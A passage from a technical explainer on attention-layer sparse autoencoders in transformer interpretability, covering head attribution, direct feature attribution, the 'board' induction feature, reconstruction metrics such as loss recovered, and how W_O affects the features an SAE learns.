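share of head k = ‖dᵢₖ‖ / (‖dᵢ₁‖ + ‖dᵢ₂‖ + …)

For the feature above, with slices of length 0.6 and 0.8, the shares are 0.6/1.4 = 43% and 0.8/1.4 = 57%.

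Adding lengths to get these percentages favours heads with small slices. Suppose a layer has eight heads, and one slice has length 0.95 while the other seven each have length about 0.12. The first head accounts for 90% of the squared length of dᵢ but gets a share of only 53%. The shares also depend on the scale of each head's z, which is arbitrary. Doubling head 2's value vectors and halving its slice of W_O would not change what the model computes, but it would double the length of head 2's slice of the same feature relative to head 1's and raise head 2's share from 57% to 73%.

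Direct feature attribution (DFA) divides up the feature's activation on one particular token. It uses the encoder, which computes the activation, where the head shares use the decoder. Before the ReLU, the activation is a dot product of z_cat with a row of encoder weights wᵢ, and this splits by head as well:

fᵢ before the ReLU = wᵢ₁·z₁ + wᵢ₂·z₂ + … + bias

Suppose each head has two dimensions, the encoder slices are (0.5, 0) and (0, 1), and the bias is zero. On one token, z₁ is (1, 2) and z₂ is (3, 1.5), so the heads contribute 0.5 and 1.5. On another token, z₁ is (4, 1) and z₂ is (2, 0), so they contribute 2 and 0.

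| | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-based share | 43% | 57% |
| DFA on the first token | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| DFA on the second token | 2 | 0 |

The feature's activation is 2 on both tokens, so the decoder multiplies the same direction by 2 each time. If the decoder slices are (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8), the reconstruction gives head 2 the vector (0, 1.6) on the second token, although the second number in that head's real output was zero. Other features or ε have to cancel the difference.

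The two attributions can disagree because the head shares are fixed for each dictionary entry, while DFA depends on each head's output at that token. They can also disagree because training doesn't force the encoder slices to have the same proportions as the decoder slices.

The head shares are useful for sorting thousands of features without running any text through the model, for instance to list the ten features most closely tied to a given head. DFA is better for explaining why a feature activated on a given token. To summarise DFA over a large dataset, the researchers square each head's contributions, add them up and divide by the total for all heads. They call the result the fraction of variance explained. Squaring exaggerates the largest contributor's share, so contributions of 0.5 and 1.5 become 10% and 90% instead of 25% and 75%.

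### Tracing a feature to earlier tokens

Each head's z is a weighted sum of value vectors, so its contribution splits again by source token:

contribution of token j through head k = aₖⱼ × (wᵢₖ·vₖⱼ)

The first factor is the attention weight on token j. The second is a dot product that measures how strongly that token's value vector activates the feature. In the example, head 2's contribution of 1.5 might come from two source tokens, A and B. If the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the dot products are 2.4 and −1.2, then A contributes 1.8 and B contributes −0.3.

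Because some contributions are negative, a single token or feature can contribute more than the total. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports an example in GPT-2 Small. A feature in an early attention layer activates inside square brackets, and a feature for the opening bracket drives it. In the sequence "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", the opening-bracket feature contributed 104% of the activation at "1", 103% at "2" and 314% at "3". The "3" comes after the inner bracket has closed, and a feature for closing brackets lowers the activation there. The 314% therefore means that two large effects nearly cancel, so a modest change to either could switch the feature off.

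Researchers usually add up the contributions from all the heads to get one figure per source token. This hides which head moved the information. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* that when several heads compute a feature together, no single attention pattern explains it. Each head's pattern may also reflect its other functions.

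### Recursive DFA

A source token's value vector comes from the residual stream at that token, which is itself a sum of earlier outputs. The same kind of attribution can therefore continue backwards through the network. Kissane and colleagues call this recursive DFA. For a given prompt, it works like this:

1. Choose an attention feature that is active at some position, and split its activation by source token.
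2. Choose a source token. Use a second SAE, trained on the residual stream, to rewrite the stream at that token as a sum of features, and calculate how much each one contributes.
3. Choose one of these residual stream features, and split its activation among the components that wrote to the stream earlier: the token and position embeddings, the earlier attention layers and the earlier MLPs.
4. Choose an earlier attention layer, and split its contribution among the features of that layer's own attention SAE.
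5. Choose one of those features, treat the source token as the new destination, and start again.

As in the thought experiment of Elhage and colleagues, the attention weights and the layer normalisation scale factor must stay frozen at their values from the original run. Every step from one attention layer back to an earlier one is then a sum of separate contributions.

The researchers traced the prompt "So Dave is a really good friend isn't" in this way, starting from a feature in layer 10 at the last token. The token "is" contributed most, at 0.52, followed by "friend" at 0.31. One of the residual stream features at "is" drew on the attention output of layer 2, which included a feature for tokens that follow "Dave". They concluded that the model carries information about "Dave" to "is", and from there to the end of the sentence.

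The arithmetic behind the path is correct, but the traced residual stream feature contributed only 0.06 of the 0.52 from "is". The largest contribution, 0.13, came from the residual stream SAE's error term, which nobody can interpret. The MLP in layer 5 contributed more to the chosen feature than any other component, including the attention layer, and the trace has to stop at that MLP.

It stops because an MLP applies a nonlinear function to its inputs. For example, if a ReLU neuron receives 3 from one feature and −2 from another, it outputs 1. Alone, the first feature would produce 3 and the second would produce 0. These don't add up to 1, so there is no uniquely correct way to divide the output between the two features.

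One way around this is to freeze the MLP too. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) does this for a small transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello. It treats each neuron's output as its input times a gate, and holds the gate at its current value. In the example the gate is 1, so the contributions are 3 and −2. That division is correct for this input, but on another input different gates are open and the connections between features change.

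Ge and colleagues replaced the MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, using a small number of active features. With this replacement, the connection from an earlier feature to a transcoder feature has the same strength on every input, as long as the attention weights are frozen. However, the transcoder only approximates the MLP, so the traced network differs slightly from the original. McDougall and colleagues have released transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, alongside the attention SAEs.

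### What a feature dashboard shows

None of this arithmetic gives a feature a name. People do that, usually with a dashboard that puts the evidence about one feature on one page. The dashboards of Kissane and colleagues contain the following:

- the 20 passages on which the feature activates most strongly, and random passages on which it activates more weakly
- for each of the top passages, the source tokens with the highest DFA
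- the share of each head in the layer
- the words whose logits the feature raises or lowers most

The source tokens are especially helpful for interpreting attention features. For example, one feature in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small activates on numbers in sequences. DFA traces its activation to an earlier "16", and the feature raises the logit of "17". Without the source tokens, the feature would seem only to activate on assorted numbers.

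Two of the authors rated 30 random features from each SAE, leaving out dead ones, and judged most of them interpretable. They counted a feature as interpretable only if all 20 of its top passages showed a clear pattern and the weaker ones fit it as well. They acknowledge that such ratings are subjective, and that a rater can be too confident about a feature or miss an abstract pattern.

A dashboard of this kind shows only passages on which the feature activates, so even more careful rating would not reveal what prevents it from activating. Friedman and colleagues looked for such cases in GPT-2 Small. One feature activates on "com" when "://" came earlier, as in web addresses, but the word "twitter" draws the head's attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. A better label than "web addresses" would be "web addresses, except where 'twitter' appears", but no collection of top passages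 would suggest the exception.

They call this an absence rule. Depending on the layer, 5% to 25% of the passages with a feature's triggering pattern also contained such a distracting token, and the feature was weaker on average in those passages. For first-layer features, they also added copies of the distracting token to the start of passages that activated the feature, and the activation fell further as they added more copies.

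### Three families of features

Kissane and colleagues found three kinds of feature in every model they studied. All three depend on carrying information forward from earlier in the text.

Induction features predict that a particular word is about to repeat. One is "'board' is next by induction", and hundreds of other tokens have their own features. To find these features automatically in the two-layer model, the researchers took every feature for which head 6 in layer 1, a known induction head, had a share of at least 60%. (Layers count from zero, so layer 1 is the second.) This gave 586 features, about 5% of those that were not dead.

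They then checked how each feature behaved on 200 passages containing the word it promotes most. An induction feature should be inactive just before the word first follows a given token, and active when that token appears again before the same word. Of the 586 features, 450 behaved this way more than 60% of the time. Only 3 of 500 control features did, all from a group in which the induction head had a share below 10%.

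The search was deliberately crude and probably missed some features, because a head can dominate a feature and still have a share below 60%, as the eight-head example showed. The size of the family is still a problem for the method. The model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and one induction feature per token would require a dictionary three times as large as the one they trained, even if it represented nothing else.

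Local context features are active for a short stretch with a clear end. One activates inside questions that begin with "Which" and raises the logit of the question mark. Three heads each account for more than 10% of its DFA, and all of them mainly move information from the word "Which". That word explains over half of the variance in the feature's DFA by source token, and over 95% when the activation is above 2. One of the heads appeared important by DFA but not by decoder weights, and the researchers could not fully explain the disagreement.

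High-level context features stay active for most of a passage and have no clear end. For example, one feature activates on text about pets and promotes words such as "dog" and "canine". A single head can compute it by attending to any earlier word about pets. Consistent with this, pet words among the source tokens explain over 90% of the variance when the activation is above 2.

GPT-2 Small also has features for repeated tokens, for names that are about to recur and for words that the model should avoid repeating. Another feature predicts "half" in phrases such as "two and a half". This surprised the researchers because it seems to require checking that the current words are "and a" and that a number came before them, which they would have expected an MLP to do.

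### The "board" feature in detail

The feature the researchers tested most thoroughly comes from the two-layer model. They hypothesized that it activates on a token's second appearance if "board" followed the first, as with the second "black" in the earlier "blackboard" example.

A feature is specific if it activates only in the situation its label describes, and sensitive if it activates whenever that situation arises. To test both, they wrote a simple rule that searches text for the pattern and compared its matches with the feature's activations.

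The feature was highly specific when it was strongly active. Nearly all of those activations were cases of "board" induction, and such cases also made up most of the feature's total activation. Its weak activations included many false positives. Kissane and colleagues suggest three causes:

- The rule was too strict and missed looser repetitions, which they confirmed by reading examples.
- The dictionary was too small, so features without an entry of their own may show up as weak mixtures of other entries.
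- Overlapping directions in superposition interfere with each other.

They didn't measure how much each cause contributes. They argue that weak activations matter less because they affect the model's predictions less. That is reasonable for this feature, but it means the label describes only the strong activations. Over a million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the rule's binary output was only 0.50.

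To test sensitivity, they searched a million tokens for places where the rule matched but the feature was off, and read all 68 they found. In their judgment, "board" was clearly not the next word in any of them, often because the text contained a stronger case of induction for some other token. In one example, from some computer code, "on" comes before "Board" in one line, and a later line contains "onChallengeAdd" and then "on" again. The rule matches because "Board" followed "on" once before, but the obvious continuation is "Challenge".

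This explanation fits how the head works, because attention weights sum to one and a better match elsewhere in the text takes attention away from "board". Suppose the value vector of "board" has a dot product of 5 with the feature's encoder weights, and the encoder's bias is −1. With an attention weight of 0.8 on "board", the activation is 0.8 × 5 − 1 = 3. If a better match cuts the weight to 0.15, the sum is −0.25 and the ReLU sets the feature to zero. The "board" feature would then have the kind of absence rule that Friedman and colleagues describe.

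Still, the researchers made this judgment after seeing the failures, and it changes the claim. The feature now stands for the pattern only in cases where the pattern is a good reason to predict "board". One could test the revised claim by checking whether the model gives "board" a low probability in those 68 places. The 68 misses are also hard to judge without knowing how often the pattern occurs in the million tokens.

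Two other interpretations failed more decisively. In a random sequence repeated twice, the feature activated only where "board" came next, whereas a general induction feature should activate on any repeated token. The feature also doesn't simply indicate that the model predicts "board". It stayed off in "In the classroom, the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", where the model confidently predicts "board", but switched on when the researchers mentioned a chalkboard earlier in the sentence.

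The feature raises the logit of "board" more than that of any other word. When they set the feature to zero wherever it was active in 10 million tokens, the model's loss rose, and 82% of the total increase came from places where "board" was the correct next word.

DFA over 10 million tokens attributes 94% of the variance to the induction head, head 6 in layer 1. Most of that head's contribution comes from earlier "board" tokens, which explain over 99.9% of the variance when the activation is above 5. To go back one more layer, the researchers changed the first "motherboard" in a passage to "chalkboard", which removes the repetition, and swapped the outputs of single heads between the two versions. This showed that the feature depends on a head in layer 0 that attends to the previous token. DFA with frozen attention could not have shown this, because that head helps the induction head find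 "board".

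## How much of the layer's effect the reconstruction keeps

The "board" feature passed most of its tests, but a dictionary could contain many features like it and still reconstruct the layer's output badly. Researchers therefore also score the whole reconstruction, using L0, normalised squared error and loss recovered.

### The three scores

L0, the number of active features, is an average over tokens. If three tokens activate 10, 20 and 30 features, L0 is 20.

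Normalised squared error compares the SAE with the laziest possible reconstruction, which is to output the average activation x̄ every time:

normalised error = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations is 0 for a perfect SAE and 1 for an SAE that always outputs the average. Explained variance is usually one minus this number. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) divides by ‖x‖² instead, which includes the constant part of the activation. Suppose an activation has an average squared length of 10, of which 9 comes from a constant vector and 1 from variation between tokens. An SAE that always outputs the constant explains 0% by the first definition and 90% by the second. An SAE that also explains half of the variation scores 50% and 95%.

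To measure loss recovered, researchers run the model on the same text three times: unchanged, with the activation set to zero, and with the activation replaced by the SAE's reconstruction. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token.

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) ÷ (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Suppose the model's normal loss is 3.0. If replacing the layer's output with zeros raises the loss to 3.5, and replacing it with the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 3.1, the score is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 80%.

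### The 2024 scores

These are the results that Kissane and colleagues published for their SAEs.

| Model and layer | Loss recovered | L0 | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 0 | 99% | 3 | 97% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 1 | 78% | 20 | 87% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 2 | 90% | 16 | 97% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 3 | 84% | 15 | 77% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 4 | 88% | 15 | 97% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 5 | 85% | 20 | 80% |
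| GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | 82% | 19 | 77% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 7 | 83% | 19 | 70% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 8 | 76% | 20 | 60% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 9 | 83% | 21 | 77% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 10 | 85% | 16 | 80% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 11 | 89% | 8 | 63% |
| GELU-2L, layer 1 | 87% | 12 | 83% |
| Gemma-2B, layer 6 | 75% | 90 | 66% |

Each figure in the last column comes from only 30 features, so the 60% for layer 8 represents 18 features, with a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 77%. The difference between layers 1 and 3 is three features and could easily be due to chance. The difference between layers 2 and 8 is probably real, since their intervals don't overlap.

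The scores for most layers are similar partly because the researchers aimed for an L0 of about 20 with 80% of the loss recovered, close to what Bricken and colleagues had reported for an MLP. The Gemma-2B SAE uses far more features and recovers less, but the researchers trained it with a different loss function, so the gap isn't a clean measure of how well the method works on a larger model. They also point out that a larger model may compute more features per token, and that nobody knows what the right L0 would be.

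### Why the same percentage can mean different things

Loss recovered is relative to how much the loss rises when the layer is zeroed, so the same percentage can leave different increases in loss. Recovering 80% leaves an increase of 0.01 if zeroing the layer raises the loss by 0.05, but 0.1 if zeroing raises it by 0.5. These increases lower the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 1% and 10%, respectively. An SAE that recovers a lower percentage can even leave a smaller increase, since recovering 60% at the first layer leaves 0.02, while recovering 90% at the second leaves 0.05. For this reason, Kissane and colleagues advise others to record the raw losses too, although their own table gives only percentages.

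Zero is also an easy baseline to beat. Setting an activation to zero removes its constant part, which later layers may rely on. Suppose replacing the activation with zeros raises the loss by 0.5, and replacing it with its average raises the loss by 0.1. An SAE that had learned nothing except its offset b could output the average every time and recover 80% of the loss. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing may be too harsh and that the average, or an activation from another text, might be a fairer replacement, but they kept zeros to match earlier work. Without the loss for the average activation, we can't tell how much of the 76% to 99% comes from the features.

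The percentage recovered is especially misleading when comparing SAEs trained on different parts of the model. Zeroing the whole residual stream destroys nearly everything the model has computed, so an SAE trained there can recover a very high percentage and still do more damage than an attention SAE that recovers a lower one.

Reconstruction error also depends on the text. In Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that the error of attention SAEs rises quickly over the first tokens of a passage and levels off after about 100. They suggest that attention has more to do when there is more earlier text to use. Kissane and colleagues trained on passages of 128 tokens, so if GPT-2 Small behaves the same way, most of their data came from positions where reconstruction is easiest. Because an average over general text may not hold for a particular task, Kissane and colleagues separately checked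 the reconstructions on the name-prediction sentences they later analysed.

A few unusual tokens can distort normalised error. Suppose 999 tokens each have a squared size of 1 and a squared error of 0.2. Adding one token with a squared size of 999 and no error lowers the normalised error from 0.2 to 0.1. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope suites leave out start, end and padding tokens. The newer Qwen Scope suite instead filters out activations above an unspecified size, so its errors are hard to compare with those of the other two suites.

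### Replacing several layers at once

These scores all come from replacing one activation at a time, but explaining a whole computation would require replacing many at once. If replacing the output of each of GPT-2 Small's 12 attention layers raised the loss by 0.05, the increases would sum to 0.6, but there is no reason to expect replacing all 12 together to raise it by exactly that much. An error in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, and therefore its queries and keys. Later heads may then attend to different tokens, and later SAEs may receive activations unlike those they were trained on. Some errors might also cancel.

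The suites don't settle what happens when several SAEs are inserted at once. Lieberum and colleagues expect people tracing circuits to do this, but their published scores are for one SAE at a time. There is some evidence on how far a single error spreads. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replaced the residual stream of Llama-3-8B at one layer and tracked the resulting error through later layers. Errors introduced at layers 4 and 8 grew severely within one or two layers, and the final predictions diverged from the normal ones by more than 11 bits. Errors at layers 24 to 30 hardly grew. In GPT-2 Small, the choice of layer made much less difference.

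An error in reconstructing one layer's attention output should usually do less damage than an error in reconstructing the whole residual stream, because the stream still carries everything else unchanged. This advantage shrinks with each additional layer replaced.

### Attention SAEs in the large open suites

In Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained attention SAEs on the concatenated z of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. These SAEs use the JumpReLU activation function, which sets a feature to zero if it falls below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The training penalty depends on how many features are active, so it doesn't push their strengths down as the L1 penalty does. Each layer has several SAEs with different levels of sparsity. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, lists one for the last layer of the 2B model that averages 77 active features out of 16,384.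 That is about four times the usual number in GPT-2 Small.

Lieberum and colleagues report the raw increase in loss instead of a percentage. In the middle layers of both models, attention SAEs raised the loss less than residual stream SAEs, even though the two had similar normalised errors. This is probably because a layer adds only a small part of the stream. For example, if the squared length is 1 for the attention output and 100 for the stream, a 20% error in the attention output is a 0.2% error in the stream.

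Llama Scope's attention SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B decompose the attention output after W_O, using dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 features with an average of 50 active. Normalised errors from the two suites would not be comparable even if they were calculated with the same formula, because W_O can enlarge some errors in z and shrink others.

He and colleagues write that their residual stream SAEs generally did better than those for other sites on sparsity, explained variance and the increase in loss. The loss result conflicts with Gemma Scope. Their definition of explained variance might favour a site with a large constant part, but it can't affect the loss. They suspect that some features are spread over the outputs of several layers, so each layer's output contains only a faint part of them. That would make attention outputs harder to reconstruct, but it doesn't explain why the two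 suites disagree. The suites differ in the models, the type of SAE and the activation, so it is unclear which difference is responsible.

Gemma Scope 2, the suite for Gemma 3 models, came out in December 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope page describes its training method as Matryoshka, in which each nested portion of the dictionary must reconstruct the activation without the rest. For the suite's residual stream SAEs, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* recommends 30 to 60 active features for most tasks.

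Together, the suites show that researchers can train attention SAEs on models far larger than GPT-2 Small. But a small increase in loss when the reconstruction replaces one layer's output is weak evidence that the features explain that layer, because removing the layer might not increase the loss much more.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The error term ε can be large even when the normalised error seems small. Normalised error measures squared length, so at a value of 0.2 the error vector is typically √0.2, or about 45%, as long as the activation's deviation from its average. If 20 active features share the other 80% equally and point at right angles to one another, each has a length of √(0.8/20) = 0.2 on the same scale, less than half that of the error. This helps explain why the largest contribution at "is" came from an error term in the recursive DFA trace of the sentence about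 Dave.

Researchers often keep the SAE's reconstruction error, ε, in the model while they edit individual features. The model's output before the edit then exactly matches the original model's, however bad the SAE is, and they can do this at many layers without any loss accumulating. But part of the computation runs through a vector that nobody has interpreted, and an edit to a feature can have a small effect because ε also contains the same information.

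Some of the remainder probably consists of features missing from the dictionary. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on artificial data missed most of the rarer features, and three of the four designs failed even when the researchers made all 3,200 features equally common. Those three still explained about 67% of the variance, but one of them closely matched only 3 true features. TopK, the fourth design, matched 99.9% of the true features. Matryoshka, Gemma Scope 2's training method, was among the three that failed, so it doesn't by itself make Gemma Scope 2's dictionaries more trustworthy.

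A wider dictionary can recover some of what is missing. In Llama Scope's residual stream SAEs, He and colleagues found a Brexit feature in a large dictionary, and its closest match in the smaller ones was a general feature for historical movements. But extra entries can also split a known feature into finer versions or represent common combinations of features. Lieberum and colleagues list as open problems how much SAEs miss, how much that matters, and whether part of the remainder is truly non-linear, which would put that part beyond a dictionary of directions of any size.

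### A certificate for the reconstruction

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal propose a formal test of whether an SAE preserves enough of a model's predictive behaviour to stand in for it. They first run the SAE on a large sample of text and collect every feature that appears among the 64 strongest on some token. They then run the model on new text, using a reconstruction restricted to this pool of features. The model's true average loss R(M) satisfies

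R(M) ≤ R(S) + g + Δη

R(S) is the average loss when the model runs on the restricted reconstruction. The gap g is the average absolute change in loss that the unrestricted reconstruction causes. The last term covers new texts that need a feature outside the pool, where η is the probability of such a text and Δ is the largest possible difference between two losses. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal keep Δ finite by averaging each prediction with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

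All three quantities are averages over unlimited text, estimated from a finite sample, so the certificate includes an allowance for sampling error. With 10,000 sequences and 95% confidence, this allowance is about 0.75 bits for Llama-3-8B. The SAE passes if the total is below the loss of a uniform guess, 16.97 bits for this model. The table shows the terms before the allowance, in bits, and how often the model's top prediction stays the same with the reconstruction in place. Totals may differ slightly because of rounding.

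| Layer | R(S) | g | Δη | Total | Same top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 0.15 | 26.29 | 1% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 0.88 | 17.05 | 18% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 0.34 | 12.52 | 36% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 7.17 | 67% |

The SAEs for layers 4 to 16 can't pass with any amount of data, but those for layers 20 to 30 can. The standard is very low, since the layer 20 SAE passes even though its reconstruction changes the model's top prediction on almost two thirds of tokens. The total counts the increase in loss twice, once in R(S) and once in g. The model's own loss is 5.29 bits, so, ignoring the smaller terms, an SAE can pass if it raises the loss by less than about (16.97 − 5.29)/2 = 5.8 bits. An increase of that size divides the average probability of the correct token by more than 50.

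Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that the certificate concerns predictions, not the meaning of features. They also note that testing the model directly, without an SAE, gives a much tighter bound on its loss. The failures at early layers may be partly due to their setup, because the Llama SAEs were trained with 192 active features but the test allowed only 64.

All of their SAEs decompose the residual stream. The mathematics would also work for an attention output, but the threshold would be almost useless there. If zeroing an attention layer raised the loss by 0.5 in natural-log units, or 0.72 bits, a reconstruction of all zeros would total about 7 bits and pass easily. A useful certificate for an attention SAE would have to compare the reconstruction with removing the layer, or with using the layer's average output, instead of with a uniform guess.

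### Controls with random models

The other main score, the share of features that people or language models find interpretable, also needs a baseline. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. They had a language model explain each sampled feature from texts that activated it, then tested whether the explanation helped identify the tokens where the feature was active.

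The scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially the larger ones. Explained variance was often similar too. The researchers also tested the trained model with each token's input vector replaced by fresh noise every time the token appeared, and the explanations then did little better than chance. This suggests that some of the structure comes from the text itself, where words recur but most are absent at any moment, a pattern that a random network can preserve. Loss recovered doesn't help as a control here, because a random model predicts text very badly with or without the SAE.

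In trained models, features from later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those from random models mostly stayed specific to one or a few. When a high share of features is rated interpretable, most of those may therefore be features such as "this token is X", which need no learned computation.

Korznikov and colleagues trained partly random SAEs on ordinary models. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. In one version, each dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, and the SAE explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained one. Each direction could still have a learned component of up to 0.6, so this version was far from purely random.

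Different dictionaries can also reach a good score. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 dictionary entries shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with an L1 penalty, like those Kissane and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small, were more consistent across starting weights than TopK SAEs.

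Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. tested only the residual stream, so there is still no random baseline for the finding that, on average, 80% of features in GPT-2 Small's attention layers are interpretable. That baseline could be fairly high, because a head with random weights still averages value vectors from earlier tokens, so an SAE might find features for words that appeared earlier in the text. The "board" feature would be much harder to get this way, because it depends on one head marking the previous token and another using the mark to find the right place.

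## Which activation to decompose, and why many features never fire

Researchers have trained attention SAEs on several vectors. Kissane and colleagues and the Gemma Scope team decompose the concatenated z, Friedman and colleagues decompose the z of one head at a time, and Llama Scope's SAEs decompose the attention output after W_O. Value vectors are a fourth candidate. The choice affects what a feature means and may affect how many features never fire.

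### Four candidate sites

| Activation | What a feature stands for | Tracing it to heads | Tracing it to source tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value vector v | Something one source token offers a head | Known in advance | Known in advance |
| One head's z | Something one head has gathered at the destination | Known in advance | DFA |
| Concatenated z | Something the layer's heads have gathered together | Decoder slices or DFA | DFA |
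| Attention output | Something the layer writes to the residual stream | DFA | DFA |

A value vector exists whether or not any later token attends to it, so a feature found there describes what a head could pass on. If the feature has a strength of 4 and the destination token attends to the source token with a weight of 0.02, the feature reaches the destination with a strength of only 0.08. In some models, including Llama-3.1-8B, several heads share one set of value vectors, so the feature doesn't belong to a single head.

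A dictionary for value vectors gives a decomposition of z without further training, because z is a weighted sum of value vectors:

strength of feature i in z = a₁fᵢ(v₁) + a₂fᵢ(v₂) + …

The result is rarely sparse, though. If 30 source tokens receive some attention and each has 10 active features, z could contain up to 300 features. An SAE trained on z has to learn a shorter description of the mixture.

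Kissane and colleagues joined the heads' z vectors so that the SAE could find features spread over several heads, while each head kept its own slice of a feature's direction. After W_O, the heads are no longer separate because they all write in the same coordinates. In the two-head example at the start, both heads write to the second coordinate of the residual stream, so a feature pointing along that coordinate could come from either. DFA still works, because the attention output is also a sum over heads and source tokens. A feature found after W_O is also already a direction in the residual stream, so researchers can compare it directly with the features of other layers or with the rows of W_U.

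### Why W_O can change which features an SAE finds

Kissane and colleagues expected an SAE to learn the same features from the concatenated z as from the attention output, because the output is a linear function of z. They chose z because it divides into one slice per head, and they did not train an SAE on the output to test their expectation.

Their argument is half right. Multiplying a decomposition of z by W_O gives a decomposition of the output with the same activations:

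W_O z = f₁W_O d₁ + f₂W_O d₂ + … + W_O b + W_O ε

Any dictionary for z therefore also gives a dictionary for the output. But an SAE trained on the output may learn a different one, because it minimises squared error and W_O changes the size of the errors.

Suppose z has two dimensions and two equally common features that never occur together. Feature A appears as (2, 0) and feature B as (0, 1). W_O halves the first coordinate and triples the second.

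| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Vector in z | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Squared error in z if the SAE omits it | 4 | 1 |
| Vector in the output | (1, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Squared error in the output if the SAE omits it | 1 | 9 |

If the dictionary has only one entry and the offsets are zero, the SAE trained on z learns A, while the SAE trained on the output learns B. Real dictionaries have thousands of entries but still seem too small for everything the model represents.

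A larger dictionary wouldn't always help. The L1 penalty lowers an isolated feature's activation by λ/2, which can remove a weak feature. With λ = 2, the SAE trained on z gives A an activation of 1 and doesn't represent B, even if its dictionary has room for both. The SAE trained on the output gives B an activation of 2 and doesn't represent A.

The two errors are guaranteed to agree only if W_O rotates or reflects vectors and scales them all by the same factor. Otherwise, W_O also changes angles between vectors. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular in z, but this W_O turns them into (0.5, 3) and (0.5, −3), which are nearly opposite.

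The output is a better place to measure error than z, because later layers receive the output and not z. Even there, squared error weights all directions equally, while later layers may depend heavily on a few of them. Training on z while minimising ‖W_O(z − ẑ)‖², where ẑ is the reconstruction, would keep the head slices and measure error at the output. Gemma 2 would need one more step, because it normalises the result of W_O before adding it to the residual stream, as Lieberum and colleagues note.

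### How many dimensions attention outputs use

How much W_O distorts z in real models is an empirical question. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured how evenly activations spread over the available dimensions. They collected 10 million vectors per site, subtracted the mean, and applied a singular value decomposition. This finds a set of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Each direction's singular value σₖ is proportional to the standard deviation along it. The effective rank is then

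pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

effective rank = exp(−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …))

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Values of 6, 2, 1 and 1 give about 3.0, because most of the variation lies along the first direction. If the activations vary along only one direction, the effective rank is 1.

Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the full dimension, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the attention output had an effective rank of about 2,520 out of 4,096.

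Wang and colleagues also tested how many of these directions matter for prediction by replacing the activation with its projection onto the strongest ones and measuring the loss recovered. The attention output needed 39.1% of its dimensions to recover over 99% of the loss, while MLP outputs needed 95.3% and the residual stream 96.9%. The gap between the attention output and the stream is if anything understated, because zeroing the whole stream raises the loss much more, so the same 99% threshold leaves room for a larger absolute error.

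The pattern held in four of six further cases in the appendix. The attention output had a lower effective rank than the MLP output in all six, but in two, both with Qwen3 models, the residual stream's was lower still. For Qwen3-8B on computer code, the effective rank was 2,000 for the residual stream and 2,410 for the attention output.

To find out where the low rank comes from, Wang and colleagues split the variance of the output along a direction e into two factors:

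variance along e = ‖u‖² × (variance of z along u), where u = W_Oᵀe

W_Oᵀ is W_O with its rows and columns swapped. The first factor is how much W_O stretches or shrinks that direction, and the second is how much z varies in that direction. In the two-dimensional example, if z varies equally in both directions, its effective rank is 2. W_O turns those equal standard deviations into 0.5 and 3, so the output's effective rank is 1.5.

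The same thing happens in Llama-3.1-8B on a larger scale. The weakest directions of the attention output are weak mainly because W_O shrinks them, and z has a higher effective rank than the output. The researchers suggest that heads write into overlapping parts of the residual stream. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads of 128 dimensions, so the heads can fill all 4,096 dimensions only if no two overlap. The overlap need not be exact, since about three quarters of the singular values are more than 1% of the largest.

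So W_O is far from a rotation, and it seems doubtful that SAEs trained on z and on the output would learn the same features. Nobody seems to have trained matched SAEs on both and compared the dictionaries.

### Low rank and dead features

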